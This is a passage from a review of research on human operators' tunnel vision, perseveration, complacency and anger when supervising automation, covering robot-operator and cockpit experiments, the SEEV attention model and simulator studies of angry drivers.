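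The GHOST result doesn't quite show that releasing the pilots' attention caused the improvement, because they lost a display and received advice at the same moment. The wording of the advice clearly made a difference. Pilots mistook an early message, "Don't land", for a bug in the simulator, whereas "Fly back to Blagnac" worked at once. A test of release alone would need one group of pilots whose instrument goes blank with no message, and another group that gets the message while the instrument stays on.

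### When stress weakens control

*Momentary lapse of control* argues that stress can temporarily put a healthy brain into a state like that of a patient with brain damage. The paper focuses on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that people use to hold information in mind, suppress habitual responses and weigh alternatives. Two chemical messengers, dopamine and noradrenaline, regulate this region. Neurons there fire less when there is too little of either, or too much, as under high arousal. High arousal also strengthens faster, more automatic responses. The person then carries on with the first plan because working out another has become too hard.

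Part of the evidence comes from a card-sorting test that clinicians use with brain-damaged patients. People sort cards by a rule that changes without notice, and some patients keep using the old rule. Pilots who made more errors on this test were more likely to continue a landing in bad weather in a simulator. In a brain-imaging study by Mickaël Causse and colleagues, people deciding whether to land took more risks when money was at stake, and those who took more risks had lower activity in this region on the right side of the brain. These correlations don't show that stress caused the lower activity or that the lower activity caused the choices.

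Unlike Easterbrook's theory, the review doesn't limit the effect to stress. Dull, undemanding work can lower activity in the same region, so bored operators should perseverate too. If they do, frustration is one of many causes and perhaps not an especially important one.

The review's account also contains some tension, since it describes both too much control and too little. It associates the feeling of loss with more prefrontal activity, which locks a person on to the goal, but stress with less activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, which leaves the person unable to change course. Both could be true of different regions or different moments.

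Researchers also don't always distinguish perseveration from tunnelling. GHOST attributes more than 40 per cent of deaths in civil air crashes to perseveration, citing the BEA. Tessier and Dehais cite what seems to be the same BEA figure, but for attentional tunnelling in light aircraft.

### The SEEV model

None of these theories says how often a person will look at a particular display. The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and others have developed since 2001, does. It treats looking as the result of four things: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA program that simulates pilots, and print it like this:

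`P(AOI) = s*S –ef*EF + ex*EX + v*V`

P(AOI) is the probability of attending to an "area of interest", such as an instrument or a window. The capital letters stand for properties of the display, and the small letters are weights that set how much each property counts.

- **S**, salience, is how strongly an event such as a flashing light catches the eye.
- **EF**, effort, is the work of moving the gaze there. The NASA program divides the angle in degrees by 90 and stops at 1.
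- **EX**, expectancy, is how often the person expects the display to change.
- **V**, value, is the importance of each task multiplied by how relevant the display is to it, added up over all the tasks.

Suppose a robot operator has a camera picture and a status panel to look at, and must read a sign and keep the robot safe. The numbers in the table are invented. Every weight is 1, and salience is 0 because nothing is flashing. The operator is already looking at the picture, so its effort is 0. The panel is 27 degrees to one side, so its effort is 27/90, or 0.3. The picture changes often (expectancy 0.6) and the panel rarely does (0.2). The picture's relevance is 0.9 to reading the sign and 0.3 to safety. The panel's relevance is 0 to reading the sign and 0.8 to safety. Then something stops the operator from reading the sign, and reading it comes to matter much more to the operator than safety.

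| | Before the block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of reading the sign | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Importance of keeping the robot safe | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of the camera picture | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 |
| Value of the status panel | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Score of the camera picture | 0 – 0 + 0.6 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0 – 0 + 0.6 + 0.84 = 1.44 |
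| Score of the status panel | 0 – 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.40 = 0.30 | 0 – 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.08 = –0.02 |
| Panel's share of looks | 0.30 / 1.50 = 20% | 0% |

Each share is a score divided by the total, with negative scores counted as zero. The panel's share falls from one look in five to none, although nothing about the panel has changed. The formula has no term for emotion. Frustration could produce this result by making the sign seem more important, but so could a bonus payment or pressure from a manager.

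The model doesn't easily explain why operators miss flashing signals. If the panel in this example starts flashing, it gets a 4 on the NASA program's salience scale and its score jumps to 3.98, so the operator should look at it. Yet most operators in the robot experiment missed a mode indicator that flashed twice. Reproducing that result requires another change, such as cutting the weight on salience to 0.1. The flashing panel then scores 0.38 and gets about a fifth of the looks, few enough that the operator could miss a brief flash. Stress or a failure to release attention might have that effect, but the formula can't show whether it does.

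SEEV has described ordinary scanning well. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that it accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in where pilots of small aircraft looked in a set of earlier studies, and 75 per cent in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. They also extended it to predict when pilots would miss an unexpected event, and compared the predictions with results pooled from 25 simulator studies. The correlation across six conditions was 0.73, but with so few points a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten.

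When Wickens and colleagues simulated pilots monitoring a display of nearby traffic, their model predicted that the pilots would miss 52 per cent of very surprising events outside the window. Adding an engine failure raised this to 83 per cent. But the researchers represented the engine failure by narrowing the simulated pilots' field of view, so the higher figure is an estimate of the effect of tunnelling, not evidence that an emergency causes it.

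Their pooled data contain better evidence on causes. Some cockpits have a display that draws the planned route as a path in the sky for the pilot to follow. Pilots using this display missed 55 per cent of very surprising events outside, compared with 33 per cent for pilots without it. The researchers attributed the difference to tunnelling on the display. Nothing had blocked these pilots' goal and the display was working as intended, so a useful and absorbing picture seems to be enough to cause tunnelling.

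### Complacency through trust and through giving up

The leading explanation of complacency is also about where attention goes. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who has watched a machine work reliably expects its display to show little that is new, and spends the time on tasks that seem to need it more. In the invented example, if the operator no longer expects the status panel to change, its expectancy falls from 0.2 to 0 and its share of looks falls from 20 to about 8 per cent. This explanation does not involve confusion or frustration. If it is right, people will check less after a long run without faults, particularly when they are busy, and more after a failure.

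"Default" trust is a hypothesis about how confusion could produce the same behaviour. A person who no longer understands the machine tries and fails to work out what it is doing. Further checking then seems pointless, because nothing on the display would help the person decide whether to step in, so the person stops looking and lets the machine carry on. "Trust" is a slightly misleading word, since the person may not believe that the machine is right. In SEEV's terms, the panel has lost most of its relevance. If its relevance to safety falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its value drops to 0.05 and the operator stops scanning it, even though they think safety is as important as before.

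Giving up in this way is plausible only if the machine does something tolerable when left alone. The Lion Air captain, for example, could not safely leave his alone. A person who can easily switch off a baffling machine will probably do that instead. People seem more likely to trust a machine by default when refusing it means extra work or an argument with a manager, and when its mistakes don't show immediately.

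Frustration should otherwise reduce complacency, because an operator whose goal is blocked has reason to expect more faults. If the operator in the example now expects the panel to change about as often as the camera picture, the panel's expectancy rises to 0.6 and its share of looks rises from 20 to 37 per cent. But when the same blocked goal made the sign more important, the panel's share fell to nothing. One person could show both effects at different times, forgetting the panel during the struggle and watching it closely afterwards. Complacency could also come first, because an operator who hasn't been checking the machine is more likely to be surprised by it, and the surprise then leads to the conflict.

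### Observations that would separate the theories

An experimenter could annoy people with something unrelated to the machine, such as a form that keeps rejecting their answers, and then have them supervise a robot that behaves normally. If arousal narrows attention, they should miss more signals at the edge of the task than people who filled in a working form. The goal-conflict theory predicts little difference, because the robot isn't blocking anything they want. The experimenter could also block the goals of people who seem to stay calm, judging by their heart rate and their own ratings. If their attention still narrows, frustration isn't necessary for tunnel vision.

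To tell these theories apart, researchers need to know what people saw as well as what they did. If an operator never looked at the battery icon, that fits Easterbrook's theory, a failure to release attention or a low score in SEEV. If the operator looked at the icon, could say afterwards what it meant and still carried on, that fits the theory that stress weakens control, unless the choice was deliberate. Researchers have to ask whether it was, as the two GHOST pilots who were testing the simulator show. Persistence during long, dull monitoring would also favour the theory of weakened control, since Easterbrook's theory predicts that attention narrows when arousal is high.

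Trust and giving up both reduce checking. Repeatedly asking people how much they trust the machine would help tell the two apart, since people who trust it should report high trust while looking less, and people who have given up should report low trust. Removing other tasks should restore checking in people who trust the machine but not in those who have given up. An explanation they can use should restore checking in people who have given up, but might make trusting people check even less. The order of events would also help, because if puzzling behaviour leads to default trust, checking should first rise as people try to understand the machine, then fall below its original level while reported trust stays low.

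## Experiments on tunnel vision when a machine acts unexpectedly

The two ground-robot studies from Toulouse test the first part of the claim more directly than an accident report can. The researchers made a robot behave in a way that most of its operators could not explain, and tracked the operators' eyes while it happened. The operators' attention narrowed, but this began before the robot did anything unexpected.

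### The robot that went home

The mission in Dehais and colleagues' 2012 paper lasted about four minutes and had four parts. The robot drove itself to the search area, then scanned for the target on its own. When it got close, a message asked the operator to take the joystick and compare the words on the target's two sides, "OK" and "KO". In the last part, an experimenter triggered a low-battery signal and the robot switched to driving itself home. Operators had about 50 seconds to work out what was happening.

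Before the mission, the operators practised both driving modes for 20 minutes, and the researchers explained four things that could go wrong: a low battery, a broken radio link, a lost satellite position and a failed ultrasound sensor. They told the operators to let the robot go home immediately if its battery was low. The operators learned the signs of each problem, practised handling each one once, and reviewed the instructions with the researchers, who checked that they had understood. The robot's departure was therefore unexplained only to operators who missed the signs of a low battery.

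An eye tracker recorded which of eight areas of the screen each person looked at, or whether they looked elsewhere. Electrodes measured heart rate, which the researchers compared with the rate during three minutes of rest beforehand. During the battery failure, the nine people who persisted differed on every measure from the four who let the robot go.

| During the battery failure | Persisted (9 people) | Let the robot go (4 people) |
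|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the camera picture | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Average number of areas looked at, out of nine | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Average heart rate above rest, in beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| People who looked at the battery indicator | 0 | 4 |

These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers grouped people by whether they kept driving the robot or let it go. Those who kept driving had to watch the camera picture, and struggling to control the robot could have raised their heart rate. Those who let go were free to look around. Their slower hearts and wider gaze may therefore be results of letting go rather than reasons for it. The researchers also did not test the differences between the two groups statistically, because the four people who let go were too few. Their tests only compare the nine persisters with themselves earlier in the mission.

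In that comparison, the persisters spent a larger share of their time looking at the camera picture in each successive part of the mission, and they were already looking at fewer areas once they had taken the joystick to read the target, before the battery failed. Operators may have been so absorbed in the target that they missed the warnings and were then puzzled when the robot left, which is the reverse of the order in the claim that a puzzling machine causes tunnel vision. An operator who was moving the joystick when the warnings appeared would have felt nothing odd until they let go, and by then the mode indicator might have finished flashing.

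After the failure, the persisters' attention narrowed further and their heart rates rose further, as the claim predicts. But the study included no missions in which the robot behaved normally, so we can't tell how much their attention would have narrowed anyway after another 50 seconds of close work. The researchers attribute the changes to the stress of the conflict, arguing that the picture was no more visually demanding than before. That seems doubtful, since steering a robot that keeps turning away is probably more visually demanding than steering one that stays where it is.

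The sample was also small. Nine of the 13 participants persisted, so the true share of people who would persist could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent, and the researchers accept that some of the persistence may have been due to chance. Only one of the four faults could put the robot in conflict with its operator, so there was only one surprising event.

The study provides evidence of tunnel vision and perseveration. Its evidence of lost situation awareness comes from the operators' own accounts, as all nine said afterwards that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. The study did not test complacency or measure frustration.

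### Making the picture disappear

The 2011 paper by Dehais and colleagues is the stronger of the two, because chance decided who got which treatment. The researchers randomly divided 23 French defence staff into a control group of 12, who did the mission as described above, and a group of 11 who received help when the battery failed. The help had four steps:

1. The camera picture vanished for one second.
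2. An explanation of the robot's behaviour appeared in its place for three seconds.
3. The picture came back with the explanation on top of it for three more seconds.
4. The explanation disappeared.

The robot stood still throughout.

Eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the target, and they said they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen. All 11 people who received help noticed the failure and understood the robot, and ten of them let the robot go. The eleventh decided that the battery would last and kept trying to read the target until the experiment ended. If the help had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

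The gaze and heart-rate measurements were consistent with this. During the failure, the helped group spent 60 per cent of their looking time on the camera picture, compared with 91 per cent for the controls, and looked at an average of 7.8 areas, compared with 4.7. Their heart rate was 1.6 beats a minute above rest, compared with 11.5 for the controls. They also shifted their gaze between areas more than four times as often as they had just before, while the controls' rate fell by about a third. Earlier in the mission, the two groups had not differed in heart rate or time spent looking at the picture.

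The help combined an interruption, an explanation and a robot that stopped moving, so the study can't show which of them worked. Eye tracking showed that in the first second, after the picture disappeared but before the explanation appeared, nine of the 11 people looked at another area. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission display and one at the map. So blanking the picture was enough to move most people's eyes, often to the right place. But everyone got the explanation a second later, so nobody knows how many would have let the robot go without it. Printing the explanation over the picture without blanking it might have worked just as well, since the operators were already looking there.

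The help arrived at the same moment as the battery failure, so these operators never had to fight the robot. The result shows that help can prevent a struggle, but not whether it can end one that has already begun. The earlier GHOST experiment in a flight simulator is better evidence on that question, because its pilots were already persisting with a landing when the instrument went blank.

Dehais and colleagues recommend the method only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and there is a serious hazard such as a likely collision, because taking information away can be dangerous. They say a system would need to analyse the situation reliably before it blanked anything. In the experiment, a person behind the scenes triggered the battery failure at the right moment.

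The 2012 paper is probably not an independent repeat of the 2011 experiment. The average ages imply that the 12 controls of 2011 had a combined age of 339 and the 13 people of 2012 a combined age of 362, so the extra person would be 23. Adding a 23-year-old to the 12 controls would give a standard deviation in age of 6.52 years, and the 2012 paper reports 6.53. The number of screen areas people looked at also fits, with a total of 56 for the 12 people and 59 for the 13. The extra person would have looked at three areas, about the average for a persister. In both papers, four people let the robot go. Neither paper mentions an overlap, but together they probably describe 24 people rather than 36. Dehais and colleagues said they intended to repeat the experiment with smaller indoor robots, more people and more kinds of conflict.

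### Pilots who looked and did nothing

The operators who fought the robot for control never looked at the battery gauge. In an airline simulator, many pilots looked at the relevant display but did not act on it.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by researchers from NASA, the University of Illinois and Boeing. Twenty airline pilots who flew only the Boeing 747-400 made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers had air traffic control change the runway and take the aircraft off its programmed route, and at three points they put an artificial indication on the panel that names the automation's current mode. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the results in 2007.

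In one event reported in Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, during cruise the researchers put the aircraft into a mode that would hold its altitude when it should have started to descend. Four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the name of the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand the cause.

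This was a real automation surprise, but only because the pilots did not register which mode was displayed or did not know what it would do. Tunnel vision can't easily account for the nine pilots who looked at the information. They seem to have failed to understand it, which is the second level of situation awareness. Dehais and colleagues cite this experiment as similar to theirs, with pilots neglecting the information they needed, but that description fits the other seven pilots better. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions, eye movements and knowledge of the automation, but not their frustration.

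Mumaw and Billman warn, from results like these, that eye tracking alone doesn't reliably show what a person has noticed. Someone may look at a display while thinking about a holiday, or notice a change from the corner of their eye. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with what people do, what they say and what they know about the system. The robot studies meet this standard fairly well, because the persisters' gaze, actions and later answers all agreed.

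The remedy depends on which of the two kinds of failure has occurred. Blanking the screen might help someone who isn't looking at the battery gauge, but it would do little for a pilot who has just read the name of the mode and doesn't know what it means.

### Displays that hold the eye

According to the 2005 review by Wickens, tunnelling can result from dealing with a fault, complacency about automation, the position of a head-up display (which puts flight information in the pilot's forward view) or the pull of realistic three-dimensional pictures. Of these, only dealing with a fault resembles the situation in the claim.

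The review also discusses how hard it is to apply laboratory findings on tunnelling to real accidents. One difficulty is that an experimenter can fully surprise each participant only once. After the first planted emergency, participants start looking for the next, so a study of 40 pilots may yield only 40 useful observations.

In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens tested 40 pilots to see whether an absorbing display causes tunnel vision. Half flew with a display that draws the route as a tunnel in the sky. The other half saw the same terrain but had to follow written headings and altitudes. On the third landing approach, a storm on the map in the corner of the screen changed direction too slowly for anyone to see it turn. About 45 seconds later, the pilots had to choose between a short route that the storm might cross and a longer detour. For half the pilots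 in each group, a controller also mentioned the storm over the radio.

Of the 20 pilots using the tunnel display, 12 noticed that the storm had turned, compared with four of the 20 without it. If the display had trapped their attention, they should have missed the turn more often. When the storm was dangerous, the tunnel pilots also flew less accurately just after it turned, which suggests that some of their attention had moved to the weather.

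This result differs from the pooled simulator data in the previous section, in which pilots with this type of display missed more of the very surprising events. That may be because those events happened outside the window, whereas the storm was on the same screen as the tunnel. The tunnel also made flying much easier, with pilots straying an average of 15 metres from the route instead of 203, so they probably had attention to spare. A display that absorbs pilots may therefore make them more likely to miss events elsewhere but help them notice events next to it.

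The radio call made as much difference as the display, raising the share of pilots who noticed the storm from four in 20 to 12 in 20. An extra alert can evidently help people who are busy but not stuck. The machine did nothing unexplained in this study, and the researchers did not measure frustration. They asked about the storm only after the flight, so some pilots may have noticed it and forgotten.

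Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, studied a related failure, inattentional blindness, which is missing an unexpected object in plain view because one's attention is on something else. Sixty people made a simulated landing on a runway with a truck on it. They were randomly assigned to fly by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. People with partial automation were the least likely to miss the truck, and the miss rates for full automation and manual flying did not differ significantly.

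Kennedy also measured the size of people's pupils, which grow with mental effort and arousal. People with larger pupils were more likely to see the truck. This doesn't fit the simple idea that arousal makes people see less, but it fits Easterbrook's theory if nobody was aroused enough to start missing useful cues. It could also mean that people who tried harder saw more. The automation behaved normally, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when a machine acts unexpectedly. The analysis uses only the overall score on NASA's workload questionnaire, not the answers about frustration.

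### Who gets stuck

Some people seem less likely to fixate than others. During the first three parts of the mission, the four robot operators who did not fixate had already spent less time on the camera picture and looked at more areas of the screen than the others. Their heart rates were also lower during the second and third parts. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such patterns might predict who will resist excessive focus. They cite an earlier study by Thomas and Wickens, in which pilots who scanned more displays, more often, were better at detecting unusual events.

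Four people are too few to establish a type. People who keep looking around the screen are also more likely to notice a battery icon turning orange, which is a simple explanation for the pattern. Their calmness may have played no part, although a calm person might find it easier to keep looking around.

A larger study examined "cognitive lock-up", in which someone spends longer on the first of several failures than on the later ones. *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes how Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center had 85 students monitor simulated displays like those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, and an engine failed soon afterwards. Jipp had also measured the students' working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short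 time) and their ability to sustain attention.

Students with better working memory were faster both to correct the first failure and to move on to the second. The influence of working memory grew from one failure to the next. This suggests that people get stuck partly because they can keep only so much in mind, which would apply to calm people too. The study didn't examine whether frustration plays a part.

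Jipp proposes selecting and training operators for these abilities, and designing automation that ranks failures by urgency. The study measured abilities that students already had, so it does not show that training would produce the same benefit. Ranking failures would make sense even if people's abilities can't be changed, because the automation would do some of the work that people with poorer working memory find hard.

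### Detecting tunnel vision from the eyes

A system that blanks a screen must detect when its operator has tunnel vision. One way is to count the areas the person looks at, but this requires someone to map every screen in advance. In *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012) used the eye-tracking data from the 2011 robot study to look for measures that would work on any screen.

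Their program labelled each moment of the recording as a blink, a jump of the eyes or a fixation, a period when the gaze stays in roughly the same place. It then sorted the fixations by length. Fixations under 240 milliseconds are thought to be too short for anything except quick searching, and those over 320 milliseconds are thought to be long enough to take in information. The program put those in between in a separate category as a buffer.

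During the battery failure, the control and helped groups differed clearly in how fast their eyes moved, how much time they spent on short fixations and how much they spent on in-between ones. They did not differ significantly in the time spent on jumps or in the ratio of fixations to jumps. The result for in-between fixations was unexpected, and Regis and colleagues take it as a sign that the boundaries at 240 and 320 milliseconds are in the wrong places for this task.

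A bigger problem is that these measures may have detected the blank screen rather than tunnel vision. The helped group's screen had just gone blank, which moves people's eyes whether or not they were stuck. The researchers also compared that group with 11 of the 12 controls, and at least three of those 11 had noticed the battery and let the robot go. A better test would use only people who got no help and check whether the measures could identify in advance who would persist.

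*Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction* (2019) examines whether gaze movements over a short period resemble those over a longer one. Thirteen people did flight-like tasks in scenarios meant to produce different levels of mental workload, and possibly tunnel vision at some of those levels. This design makes the two difficult to separate, because a signal that changes with the scenarios may reflect workload rather than tunnel vision.

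Several studies have found that people who missed an unexpected object looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it. This seriously limits any detector based on where the eyes point, which might catch an operator who never looks at the battery gauge but would miss one who looks at it without registering the reading. Kennedy's result suggests pupil size as an alternative, but Kennedy also discusses an earlier desktop experiment in which pupil size did not distinguish people who noticed the unexpected object from those who missed it.

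### When a narrow focus helps

Concentrating on one task is sensible when a person stands to lose little by neglecting other things, and it can make taking over from a machine easier.

Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, tested this in 2025 with 48 people, about a quarter of whom had flown before. Participants had four tasks at once: keeping a moving cursor in the middle of a square with a joystick, watching gauges, changing radio frequencies and managing fuel tanks. Sometimes a machine did the joystick task reliably, sometimes it failed half the time, and sometimes participants did it themselves.

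The researchers also told participants to put the joystick task first in "stormy weather" and to treat all four tasks equally in good weather. After each trital, participants got a score based on how often their eyes had moved from one task to another, which rewarded fewer moves in the storm and more in good weather. Every participant worked under all six combinations of weather and automation.

When the machine failed and people had to take over the joystick, those with a narrow focus were modestly more accurate in the first two seconds, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. However, people with a narrow focus responded to fewer changes on the gauges (4.7 on average, against 5.4) and let the fuel drift further from its target level (by 555 units, against 420). Their overall performance on the four jobs was also worse. The best results came from a broad focus with a reliable machine.

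The failures in this experiment weren't very surprising to participants, who knew that the machine might stop at any time and trusted the unreliable version much less than the reliable one (average ratings of 3.3 and 5.4). The study therefore provides little evidence about how people react to a machine whose behavior they can't explain. The researchers used the NASA workload questionnaire only for a total score, not to measure frustration separately. The total was slightly lower when participants concentrated on one task.

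The narrow focus helped in Stasch and Mack's experiment because the researchers had directed people's attention to the task that was about to fail. The robot operators were concentrating just as hard on the target, but the problem was in the battery. If the fuel system had failed instead in Stasch and Mack's experiment, the people watching the joystick task would probably have been the last to notice.

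## Experiments that induce anger or measure frustration

The robot and cockpit experiments surprised people and recorded what they looked at, but weren't meant to change how they felt. To learn whether an emotion does harm by itself, researchers have to induce it in some people and not others, then give everyone the same task. Most who have tried this made car drivers angry. Unlike frustration, which needs only a blocked goal, anger usually needs someone or something to blame. But a blocked goal often leads to both, so anger is a reasonable place to start.

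### Angry drivers in a simulator

Jeon, Walker and Gable (2014), in *Anger effects on driver situation awareness and driving performance*, randomly assigned 30 students to write for 12 minutes about either a time they had been angry or the ordinary events of the day before. In the first group, anger rose from 1.3 to 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is still mild. Only two of the 15 students in that group wrote about road rage. Most of the others described things like quarrels with colleagues or bad jobs.

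Everyone then drove a simulated route for 13 minutes and met ten hazards, including a boy who ran out from behind a parked car and two deer crossing the road. Drivers could see each hazard three to five seconds ahead, and the researchers expected anyone with good situation awareness to respond smoothly. An observer scored each hazard 0 for a smooth response, 1 for a near miss with screeching brakes and 2 for a crash. After the drive, the students answered questions about what they had seen.

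| Average result | Angry (15 people) | Neutral (15 people) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard score, from 0 (best) to 20 (worst) | 5.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Score on questions about the last scene | 3.8 | 4.2 | No |
| Score on questions about the whole drive | 0.9 | 1.7 | Borderline |
| Score on questions irrelevant to driving, such as restaurant names | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Driving errors | 9.5 | 5.7 | Yes |
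| Top speed, in miles per hour | 74 | 70 | Yes |

Anger clearly made the driving worse. The evidence that it reduced situation awareness is weaker, because the hazard score measures how well people drove. Someone going faster has less room to stop for a deer, even if they see it just as early. The questions about the last scene came closest to testing awareness directly. The groups hardly differed on them, though a single short quiz could easily miss a real difference. The angry drivers also remembered fewer restaurant names, so they may have taken in less of everything or, as the researchers acknowledge, tried less hard at the quiz. With so few people, the true gap in hazard scores could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly three points. The paper doesn't say whether the observer knew which drivers were angry.

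The drivers' own ratings did not reflect any of this. Before setting off, the angry group rated their confidence, accident risk and safety about the same as the neutral group did, and afterwards the two groups reported the same workload. The drivers whose anger had risen most were not the ones who drove worst. Jeon and colleagues conclude that anger affected the drivers without their noticing, so they didn't compensate by slowing down, as people often do when talking on the phone. Another possibility is that the memory mattered more than the feeling. The researchers suggest that the students were still going over the old quarrel and that this caused tunnel vision, but they did not track anyone's eyes. If they are right, a machine that annoys its operator might have a different effect, because the operator would be thinking about the machine, which is part of the task.

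The same three researchers then tested whether a speaking software agent in the car could counter the effect. In *The effects of social interactions with in-vehicle agents* (2015), 60 students drove with one of two such agents after an anger or neutral induction. Both agents reduced the drivers' anger and workload and improved their situation awareness and driving. Situation awareness statistically mediated the effect of anger on driving, meaning that it accounted for much of the link between the two. This supports the claim that emotion comes first and lost awareness second, but a mediation analysis can't establish that order by itself. The result also doesn't show that calming the drivers helped, because a voice in the car may keep drivers' attention on the road whatever their mood. A follow-up thesis, *Exploring the Effects of Language on Angry Drivers' Situation Awareness*, found that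 angry drivers had better awareness when the agent spoke their native language than when it spoke their second. The native-language agent may have informed drivers better because it was easier to follow, though a familiar language might also be more soothing.

### Where angry drivers look

The best evidence that anger narrows attention comes from eye tracking. In *Situational driving anger, driving performance and allocation of visual attention* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016), 24 drivers completed two similar drives, one in a neutral mood and one after a five-minute video about traffic that was meant to anger them. When angry, they scanned a narrower area, and they braked later and harder for a car merging from the side. They dealt with emergencies in the centre of the road as well as when calm. Easterbrook's theory predicts this pattern. However, the angry drivers also went faster and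 followed other cars more closely, which might itself have kept their eyes on the road ahead. Anger affected experienced drivers as much as novices.

*Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* (2024) found the same narrowing in people supervising a machine. Forty-seven taxi drivers, some angry and some calm, used a partly automated car in a simulator. The angry drivers looked less widely from side to side, and when they had to take over, they were slower and steered less steadily. When taking over was optional, they were more likely to switch the automation off, which is the opposite of complacency. In *Effect of situational factors known to elicit anger*, 313 people imagined themselves in a highly automated car and said how willing they would be to take over. They were more willing when the driving conditions conflicted with the goal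 of the trip, which is close to the definition of frustration, although they only read about these conditions.

Other studies found little or no narrowing. Maillant, Jallais and Dabic (2025), in *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving*, put 47 people in a simulated self-driving car. Some first wrote about an angry memory, some had a drive with four irritating events, some did both and some did neither. The writing didn't measurably change where people looked in the last minute of the drive. This is weak evidence against narrowing because each group had only 10 to 13 people, and the anger from the writing had faded by the end of the drive among those whose drive was uneventful.

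Unusually, the same study asked people to rate anger and frustration separately. Frustration ratings differed between the groups after the writing task but not after the drive, even though about half the people had sat through events designed to annoy them. Those events were annoying but not puzzling, so the study doesn't test unexplained behaviour. It suggests that being held up in a car they aren't driving may not frustrate people much.

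Anger is also hard to induce. For *Are car-following performance and pedestrian detection altered by anger?*, Techer, Jallais and colleagues recruited people who said they angered easily while driving, put a slow car in front of them and told them they were running late. Only 18 of the 40 became both angrier and more aroused. Those 18 were no slower overall to spot pedestrians than the comparison group. Because the researchers kept only the people who got angry, the two groups may have differed in other ways, so this result is weak evidence either way. In *Situational (state) anger and driving* (2012), angry drivers went through more yellow lights but handled emergencies as well as other drivers, so anger can make people take risks without making them miss things.

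Anger may help people respond to alarms. Techer, Jallais and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Impact of Anger State on the Three Attentional Networks*, asked 41 people to report which way an arrow pointed while ignoring other, misleading arrows. On half the trials a tone sounded first. When nothing on the screen indicated where the arrows would appear, the tone sped up the angry people by about 55 milliseconds and the control group by about 22. Anger did not significantly affect how well people shifted attention to a new place or ignored the misleading arrows. The control group had been listening to music and was less aroused than before, so their relaxation may explain part of the difference. Still, the result doesn't fit the idea that anger makes operators less responsive to warnings.

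Anger could also cause people to miss things without narrowing their gaze. In *Effects of driver anger state on driving performance and attention*, 33 people followed a motorcycle in a simulator while researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains. When angry, they weaved more and had a weaker early brain response to what they saw. The weaker response may mean they took in less even when looking in the right place.

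### Fear and happiness

Strong or unpleasant feelings may not all narrow attention, so it may matter whether a machine makes its operator angry, frustrated or afraid. *Effects of specific emotions on subjective judgment, driving performance, and perceived workload* (Jeon, Walker and Yim, 2014) compared 70 students who had been made angry, fearful, happy or neutral. The angry and happy students drove worse than the neutral and fearful ones. Fear had no significant effect on driving, on the drivers' judgement of their own safety or on workload.

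Fear is unpleasant and arousing, so neither quality alone can explain why the angry students did worse. Anger and happiness may both make drivers eager to press on, whereas fear may make them more careful. If so, frustration would probably act more like anger than like fear. But this is an inference from two related emotions, and the study measured driving errors rather than tunnel vision.

The Air France and Lion Air pilots were at least as likely to have been afraid as angry, so a finding about angry students may not apply to them.

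### A teammate called Alice

In all these driving studies, the anger came from a memory, a video or the traffic. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) comes closer to the claim because the supposed machine was a member of the team. Three players steered a spacecraft in virtual reality through a series of shrinking rings. One controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed, and each had a different view. Ten teams consisted of three people. In 12 others, two people flew with "Alice", an experienced member of the research team who spoke through a voice changer and whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI.

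The teams with Alice got through fewer rings. The test statistic implies a very large gap of about two standard deviations, but the true gap may well be smaller. The separate results for each ring size imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation on the large rings and about one on the medium and small rings. The teams with Alice remained behind across three sessions at least a day apart, even as the players came to trust Alice more and to rate her as helpful as a human in the same role.

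Alice's partners also pressed their controls more often than they did in all-human teams, though Alice pressed about as often as a human speed pilot. They talked less, their pupils were wider, and they blinked more, which could mean either heavier mental load or less engagement. Qin and colleagues think the players got in the team's way by compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings.

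That might well be frustration, but the researchers report no rating of it, and wide pupils also fit excitement, wariness or effort. The extra presses may have come from the way Alice flew. She was an expert using a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, while her human counterparts were beginners in headsets, and if she flew at different speeds, her partners would have had more correcting to do. The two kinds of team also flew in separate phases of the study, with different people, so some of the differences between them may not come from believing that Alice was a machine.

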